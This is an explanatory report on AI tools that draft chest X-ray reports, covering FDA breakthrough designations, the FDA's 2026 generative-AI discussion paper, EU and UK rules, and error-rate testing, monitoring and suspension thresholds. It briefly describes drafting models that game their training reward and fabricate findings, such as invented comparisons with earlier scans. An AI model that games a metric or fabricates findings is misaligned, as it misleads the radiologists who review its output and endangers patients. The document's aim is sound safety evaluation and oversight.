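Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 chest X-rays a month, five of which show a pneumothorax. If an update raises the share of pneumothoraces that the drafts omit from 20% to 30%, the average number of omissions rises from 1 a month to 1.5. That change is far too small for one radiologist to notice, even one who finds every pneumothorax. A radiologist who relies on the drafts may miss some of the omitted cases and see no change at all.

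Radiologists would notice some changes, such as DPO more than doubling the length of CheXagent's reports. But the dangerous errors tend to be rare, and to measure them a hospital has to pool cases from many radiologists and have a reliable answer for each case. Readers may also get worse when the software does, as they did in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues.

### What a Breakthrough designation means

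Three companies with drafting products received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation in 2026.

| Company | Month | What the product does |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita | March | Interprets chest X-rays and drafts results for a physician to review |
| Aidoc | June | Drafts text from chest X-rays; the designation applies to four life-threatening findings |
| Harrison.ai | November | Drafts reports from the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history |

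Mosaic Clinical Technologies, Cognita's parent company, announced the first, and Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers the second. The limit to four findings, reported in Palmer's article, shows how a company can narrow an open-ended product to something it can test.

The FDA's designation programme supports devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of serious conditions. It gives companies more frequent contact with the agency, priority review and, where appropriate, more flexible clinical trials. Blankemeier said this had shortened Cognita's development cycles from months to weeks. Designation does not allow a company to sell the device, and it does not mean the FDA has judged the device accurate. The agency usually does not explain, even to the company, why a device qualified.

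Palmer puts the number of devices with an FDA breakthrough designation at nearly 1,300. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, the company's press release, states that only 16% have received marketing authorization. Many of the others are still in development, so they can't all be counted as failures.

After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that was "generative AI-enabled". Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) appears to contradict this by mentioning UpDoc, a language-model product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, so the FDA may not count it as generative AI. Either way, UpDoc does not draft radiology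 reports.

Some Radiology Partners practices and some Aidoc customers already use these tools in research studies. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut planned to try Aidoc's product in its emergency departments and intensive care units.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and invited comments until October 19. The agency stressed that the paper is not guidance and does not settle whether the FDA has the legal authority to adopt the ideas in it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance years later.

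*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA's proposal to judge risk on two axes. The first is the activity the software performs, with four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone towards an action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

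In one of the FDA's examples, according to Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low on the grid. In another, advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain is high, even though the software only provides information. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not move it lower on the grid.

Before a product reaches the market, the FDA would test it in two stages, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The first is benchmarking, in which a company runs the finished product on large sets of test cases. The proposed benchmarks have ten elements, and several correspond to known weaknesses of drafting models:

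- Calibration, where false confidence counts as a safety failure.
- Measurement, which Amy Hong of Stanford, who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer is a general weakness.
- Reproducibility, which includes whether repeated runs on the same input give consistent answers.
- Communication, which includes whether the output encourages automation bias.

A language model could grade the answers if it is independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. This would make large tests affordable, but the results would depend partly on which model does the grading, as they do with RadMatch.

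The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA lists five methods:

1. Run the product on past cases.
2. Run it on current cases but hide its output from the people providing care, known as shadow deployment.
3. Have actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Test it in a prospective study.

Actors are useful for testing a chatbot but not a tool that reads X-rays. The first two methods could measure how many errors a draft contains, and clinicians could then judge how serious those errors are. These steps wouldn't show how many errors would remain in the signed report, because no radiologist has used the draft to write one. A prospective study or a controlled reader study could measure that, though the FDA suggests that not every product would need a prospective study.

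### Where a draft report falls on the axes

How a draft report is classified depends on its wording and on who receives it. A findings section that only describes the image is closest to non-directive information, while an impression that recommends a CT scan directs the reader towards an action. A mistake about age-related wear in the spine could cause limited harm, and a missed pneumothorax could cause severe harm. Since the same model writes about both conditions, the FDA would probably have to assess the product by its worst plausible error.

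The American College of Radiology had proposed a simpler scheme with three risk tiers in a January 2025 letter to the FDA, before the discussion paper appeared. The lowest tier is for workflow tools that raise few safety concerns, the middle tier is for drafts that a qualified physician reviews and can correct, and the highest is for output that affects patient care with "minimal, nominal, or no" qualified review. The table compares the two schemes, with the FDA positions inferred from the agency's definitions.

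| How a hospital uses the draft | Likely position on the FDA's axes | College's tier |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reads the image and corrects the draft | Non-directive or action-directing, with severe possible harm | Middle |
| A radiologist signs most drafts after a glance | The same, if the product's official purpose is the same | Highest |
| The draft goes straight to the patient or the ordering doctor | Action-directing or autonomous, with severe possible harm | Highest |

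The software in the second row is the same as in the first, and the company can truthfully say that a radiologist approves every report. The risk is higher only because of how the radiologist works, which a regulator such as the FDA can't see in an application.

The College and Harrison.ai nevertheless want the FDA to rely less on reader studies. The College argued in 2025 that these studies are less useful because the intended users are varied and poorly defined. It preferred testing the software alone, stating clearly who is qualified to use it, and monitoring it at each hospital. Harrison.ai supports a similar suggestion from a public comment and cites the cost of reader studies.

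This position is reasonable for a product that marks one finding but weaker for one that drafts reports. Drafts can be accurate on average and still lead a radiologist to overlook an abnormality that a draft omits. Testing the software without radiologists cannot detect this effect. The College's proposed monitoring would partly address this by comparing drafts with the final reports, but the comparison would miss any omission that the radiologist also overlooked.

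### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

In the most contested part of the discussion paper, the FDA considers whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the company monitors it closely after release. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

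Innolitics, whose business includes building such tests, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can find failures that no one predicted. It also notes that small companies can go bankrupt before they finish the premarket work.

Lenz is more doubtful. Earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after release to fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. RSNA, writing before the discussion paper, called the existing systems for monitoring AI after release underdeveloped. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may rely heavily on companies to provide updates.

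Four months earlier, the FDA had cited the limitations of postmarket monitoring when it denied Harrison.ai's petition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The denial is compatible with the discussion paper, because the petition would have removed premarket review altogether, while the paper only raises the possibility of a lighter review. But the limitations of postmarket monitoring are a practical problem for both.

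Monitoring works best for common errors. If clinicians review 400 reports a month and a dangerous error occurs in one report in 1,000, they will find none in about two out of three months. Meanwhile, a hospital system with 50,000 reports a month would produce about 50 such errors every month. For rare, urgent findings, a test set with many examples would reveal errors sooner, and before any patient is exposed.

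Companies differ on how urgently they need new rules. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said many companies are sticking to administrative tools that avoid device regulation until the FDA explains what it wants. Covington says the FDA has not explained how the two axes relate to its existing device classes or how much evidence each position on the grid would require.

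### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis is at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, and moves higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation called a notified body assesses the product without requiring a predicate, and the company can then apply the CE mark and sell it. The EU AI Act adds a premarket conformity assessment for high-risk AI, according to Medical Device Network.

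A drafting tool therefore doesn't have to resemble an older product or fit the American categories of detection, diagnosis and triage. The company still needs clinical evidence, however, and testing thousands of possible statements is just as difficult. Great Britain has its own regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, but also accepts CE-marked devices.

Europe has gone further than the United States in allowing software to report without a radiologist. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and passes the rest to radiologists. The CE mark permits the product's sale, but national rules and hospital policies also affect whether anyone can use it without a radiologist.

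ChestLink avoids fabricating abnormalities in its autonomous reports by issuing them only for images it classifies as normal. The remaining risk is that it misses a finding, since no radiologist reads the image to catch the error. The College's scheme would put ChestLink in the highest tier, although its text is far simpler than a full draft report.

Harrison.ai says more than 40 NHS trusts use its products and that AI assistance is far more routine in Europe than in the United States. The company's own claims concern its products in general, so they do not show that British or European hospitals routinely use models that draft full reports.

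## What to require before and during clinical use

Until the FDA sets specific tests for drafting software, developers and hospitals must decide what evidence is enough. The table lists nine requirements, each labeled as a "rule" that already applies to authorized devices under US regulation, a "proposal" recommended by a professional body, or an "inference" drawn here from the evidence on drafting errors.

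The reading times assume five minutes per X-ray. Northwestern's radiologists took just over three minutes to write a report without a draft, and the remaining time is for comparing the results.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Who runs it | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded radiologists check drafts against the images and count fabrications and omissions separately, by severity | A good average hides dangerous errors | Developer, with outside radiologists | 75 hours for 300 X-rays and three readers | Inference |
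| Test with a metric that was not the training reward | Reward hacking | Developer | Computing time | Inference |
| Disclose the preference data and the reward | Hospitals don't know which errors to expect | Developer | Staff time, some loss of secrecy | Proposal for training data, inference for the reward |
| Run a silent trial on local cases | The model or its inputs fail at this hospital | Hospital | Set-up, and reading the disagreements | Proposal |
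| Repeat all error counts after preference tuning | One error falls while another rises | Developer | At least as much as the first test | Rule for significant changes, inference for the content |
| Log edits between draft and signed report | Performance changes over time | Hospital | Storage and analysis | Proposal |
| Have radiologists read a random sample without the draft | The reviewer misses the same error as the draft | Hospital, or several together | 25 hours per 300 X-rays | Inference |
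| Report incidents, with the draft attached | Rare harm goes unrecognised | Hospital and developer | Staff time | Rule for serious harm, inference for the draft |
| Set thresholds for suspension in advance | A faulty model stays in use | Hospital | Lost time savings during a suspension | Proposal, with the numbers below as inference |

### Tests before the first patient

A hospital needs separate error rates as well as an overall acceptance rate. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The rate of false findings was 11.3% for the AI and 9.7% for the radiologists, and the rate of missed findings was 18.5% for the AI and 17.8% for the radiologists. The radiologists' rates provide a standard for judging the AI's. But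 the figures don't show how many errors were dangerous. A hospital could learn this if the readers also used a severity scale such as CRIMSON's.

The readers should not know who or what wrote each report, and they have to see the images, because reference reports leave out some findings. Careful radiologists often disagree about omissions, so three readers with written rules are a reasonable minimum.

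An automatic score can cover many more cases, but it should not be the score used as the reward in tuning. Using a different metric is only a partial safeguard, since most metrics rely on the same reference reports. The test cases should also be new to the model. Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which subtle changes to a programming benchmark lowered the scores of 51 models by an average of 39.4%, which suggests that the models were fitted too closely to the original questions.

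Disclosure should cover who or what chose the preferred reports, which errors the preference pairs contained, whether the preferred reports mentioned scans the model never received, and how the reward worked. Hospitals could use this to decide what to look for. They should check closely for fabrications if a model was trained to raise CheXbert F1, and for omissions if it was trained on RadGraph F1.

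The American College of Radiology asked the FDA to require detailed documentation of a model's origins and training data, but did not mention the rewards used in tuning. Companies may regard their preference data as a trade secret, but they could give the full details to the FDA and a summary to hospitals.

In a silent trial, or shadow deployment, the tool drafts reports, but no one providing care sees them. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which is not binding, recommends testing on local data against measures chosen in advance. Radiologists in a silent trial write their reports without seeing the drafts, so every signed report is an independent reading to compare with the draft, and no extra readings are needed. This comparison is no longer available once the tool goes live.

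Silent trials can also expose faults in a hospital's own systems. During Northwestern's 11-week trial of pneumothorax alerts, the software flagged 78 studies, and the radiologist's report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56. Huang and colleagues found that six of the flagged studies did not meet the alert criteria and were flagged because the patient's location or earlier imaging results reached the software too late. If an earlier scan reached a drafting model too late, the model might invent a comparison with it.

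### How many reports to check

Suppose radiologists check n drafts and find no serious fabrication. If the true rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If radiologists find no serious fabrications in 300 drafts, the upper limit on the rate is 0.99%. A hospital system with 50,000 reports a month could therefore have almost 500 drafts with serious fabrications each month and see none in a sample of 300. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, radiologists would need to check about 3,000 drafts and find no serious fabrications. One serious fabrication in a sample of 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

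Omissions are harder to measure because they occur only in patients who have the abnormality. If 0.5% of chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, 300 consecutive X-rays will contain one or two on average. Even with 100 cases, if the drafts miss 20, the true omission rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Developers who search archives for such cases should include small and uncertain ones, because a test set with only obvious cases would make the model look safer than it is.

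Comparing two versions of a model, or two periods, takes more reports. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 reports in each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of pneumothoraces that drafts omit requires 290 patients with a pneumothorax in each group. A radiologist who sees five such patients a month would need almost five years to collect one group.

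### Retesting after preference tuning

Preference tuning can reduce one type of error while increasing another, so a developer has to repeat all the error counts after each round of tuning. A small test isn't enough, because even a rise from 64% to 85% in drafts with serious errors could have been chance in a reading of 33 imaging studies.

Developers can reduce the work by having both versions draft reports for the same images. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 1% of drafts and the new one in 2%, and the new version repeats half of the old one's errors. About 1,600 images would be enough, compared with a total of 4,600 if each version were tested on a separate group. The readers also need to study each image only once.

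Comparing many error rates makes a false alarm more likely. Fabrications and omissions, each in four grades of severity, give eight rates to compare. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 34%. The developer should therefore state in advance which rates will determine the result, and urgent fabrications and urgent omissions are the obvious choices. The test should also have to rule out an increase above a stated size, because a small study can easily miss one.

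FDA rules already require a new 510(k) for a cleared device if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, but a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can make that unnecessary. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan cover the planned changes, how they will be tested, and their likely impact. The international regulators' forum IMDRF (2026) also calls for companies to set the acceptance criteria in advance.

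Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, a company will probably need a new submission before releasing an update that fails the agreed criteria, even if its plan includes the change. The FDA also recommends that the product's labelling describe the "training, tuning, and test data" behind an update. Tuning data usually means cases for adjusting a model's settings, so the recommendation does not clearly cover preference pairs.

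How the agency would apply these rules to preference tuning is an inference:

| Change | Could a PCCP cover it? |
|---|---|
| New preference pairs from the same kind of source, with the same reward, inputs and intended use | Probably, if the plan limits each type of serious error separately |
| A different reward | Possibly, if the plan names the reward and the tests |
| Tuning on whatever edits radiologists happen to make | Unlikely without rules for selecting the edits |
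| A new kind of scan or patient group | Probably not |
| Release of reports without a radiologist's review | No, because the intended use changes |

Two summaries of FDA policy support this division. StarFish Medical, an engineering firm, lists a lower false-positive rate among suitable changes and warns that the agency is unlikely to accept vague descriptions. A law-firm article on JD Supra, about draft guidance for all devices, says major changes to intended use, including those that need new clinical data, are generally unsuitable. A fresh reading of archived X-rays may count as new clinical data, a question to settle with the FDA before submission.

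Hospitals also need to know about updates. Under the College's practice parameter, manufacturers should notify customers before deploying a new version, and hospitals should record which version they are using. Without that record, a hospital can't connect a rise in errors with an update.

### What edits reveal, and what they miss

Northwestern's system stored every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the signed report and the time taken. Once a hospital has such a system, logging takes little extra work, but someone still has to separate medical corrections from changes of style. *RADAR (2026)*, a set of CT cases, shows one way to do this. GPT-4o listed the differences between preliminary and final reports, and a radiologist corrected the list. Each edit was then graded critical, moderate or negligible. The project left out edits about earlier scans, but a hospital should keep them because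 they would include many corrections of invented comparisons.

Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, the largest US radiology practice, described an audit of AI-written impressions to the FDA's advisers (transcript, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, 2024). She said a panel of radiologists reviewed 3,000 impressions before and after editing. The rate of clinically significant errors fell from 4.8% to 1%, and half of the remaining errors were new ones that radiologists had introduced while dictating their corrections.

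The software wrote those impressions from findings that radiologists had dictated, not from images. A radiologist could find most errors by rereading the text, so the result probably overstates how well editing would work for drafts written from an X-ray. Kottler's examples are still useful for training reviewers. The software tended to fill in details that radiologists usually mention but had left out, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was stable. She argued that telling radiologists which errors to expect is much more useful than general warnings to be careful.

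The amount of editing also depends on the editor. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of clinic notes rather than radiology reports, the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Hospitals should therefore compare how much each radiologist edits with how much that radiologist edited in the past.

A fall in corrections can be a warning sign. Suppose the drafts for 1,000 X-rays omit ten serious findings. If the radiologists add seven of them, the log shows seven corrections and three omissions reach the signed reports. If the radiologists come to trust the drafts and add only four, the model appears to have improved because there are fewer corrections, but six omissions reach the signed reports.

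To detect fabricated findings, a second radiologist has to read a random sample of the images without seeing the draft or the signed report. A third can settle disagreements. Hospitals could also send extra cases for review, such as drafts signed within seconds, but only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate.

Edit logs are a readily available source of preference pairs, with the signed report as the preferred version, but training on them unfiltered may teach a model to fabricate. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 45% of clinical notes edited by clinicians contained at least one addition that the AI's input did not support. In an experiment with simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, training on the raw edits made models write more unsupported content. Filtering out such edits largely prevented this and kept much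 of the improvement. In radiology, a common example would be a radiologist adding "unchanged since March" after looking at a scan the model never received.

### Assess-AI and other monitoring

The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a national registry for monitoring imaging AI. Hospitals send it the AI's results, the text of the signed reports, scan details and patient demographics, without names. A language model extracts findings from each report, for example by answering whether the radiologist reported a brain haemorrhage. The College's *Assess-AI FAQs* calls these answers "surrogate ground truth", because no radiologist has checked them. The registry calculates how often the AI and the report agree, and compares each hospital with others.

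Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and locations, plus $500 for hospitals new to the College's registries. Staff time costs extra. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, advise hospitals to review agreement monthly and investigate cases when it crosses a set threshold. They expect most of the work when a product goes live and when the scanner or model changes.

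The Assess-AI registry is not yet suited to tools that draft reports. The American College of Radiology (2026) lists 12 uses, including pneumothorax, pleural effusion and misplaced tubes, each limited to a single finding or measurement. A hospital could convert drafts into such labels, but the registry would compare them with the signed reports and count any error that the radiologist overlooked as agreement. It would be more informative during a silent trial, or if independent readings replaced the signed reports.

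Extracting the labels can also introduce errors. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance (2025)* used language models to identify brain haemorrhage in report impressions from 29,766 head CTs. The best models reached an AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Published results from routine monitoring are scarce. *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, in Radiology Business, reported that four health systems were fully live in Assess-AI, with dozens more preparing to join. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe the Mayo Clinic's efforts to monitor 17 algorithms it built, and note that few reports of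 practical experience exist.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a trial of software that monitored two chest X-ray AI products at two NHS trusts. Over three months, agreement between radiologists and the AI was stable at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers saw the rise as a possible sign of growing automation bias, which is also relevant to AI-drafted reports, but a change in patient mix could have the same effect. Rising agreement alone therefore cannot show that a product has become safer.

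### When to suspend a model

The College advises practices to define "stop rules" but leaves the numbers to them. Suppose a hospital accepts a serious error in 1% of signed reports, about the rate in Kottler's edited impressions, and has radiologists independently read 300 reports a month. At that rate, it would expect three serious errors a month. The table shows the probability of crossing each of two possible thresholds in a given month.

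| True rate of serious errors | Seven or more in the sample | Ten or more in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 39% | 8% |
| 3% | about 80% | 41% |

Seven errors would be a sensible trigger for an investigation, and ten for suspension. The lower threshold would detect a doubling of the error rate within three months about 78% of the time, but it would also produce at least one false alarm in about a third of years. The higher threshold would rarely lead to the suspension of a sound model, but it would often miss a bad one, so the hospital should also add up the results over several months.

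Some events should prompt a suspension without waiting for statistical evidence, such as an update that swaps left and right or drafts attached to the wrong patient. Suspension is practical only if the hospital can return to the previous version or to ordinary dictation.

US rules already require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. When a report written with a drafting tool misses a pneumothorax, staff may record the miss only as the radiologist's mistake. The incident report should therefore include the original draft, the model version and the inputs the model received.

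### Whether audits use up the time that drafts save

The strongest practical objection to these audits is that they need the same scarce radiologists the drafts are meant to help. Huang and colleagues report that Northwestern saved just over 63 hours in total across 11,980 reports, or about 19 seconds each. (Their 29-second estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between radiologists.) Independently reading 300 X-rays would take 25 hours, or 40% of the total saving, and reading two groups of 2,300 X-rays would take about 380 hours, or six times the saving.

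The objection is much weaker at a larger scale. The number of reports needed for a given precision hardly depends on how many reports a hospital produces, while the time saved grows with every report. At 19 seconds saved per report, a system with 50,000 reports a month would save about 264 hours, and a monthly audit of 300 reports would use less than a tenth of that. Independently reading one report in 100 takes an average of three seconds per report produced. The audit would use up the whole saving only if the hospital checked about one report in 16.

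A small practice with 2,000 X-rays a month would save less than 11 hours and spend 25 on the audit if it worked alone. Ten such practices that use the same version of a model could split the audit and read 30 X-rays each, which would take about a quarter of the time they save. Pooling the results could hide a problem at one site, such as earlier scans that never reach the model, so each practice would still need its own silent trial and edit log.

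The developer should run the expensive comparisons between model versions, since it can do so once for all customers. Hospitals may also be able to replace some of their existing peer review with the independent readings, and a second reader sometimes finds an abnormality in time to help the patient. If even a shared audit cancels out the time a drafting tool saves, the hospital has little reason to accept the added risk.
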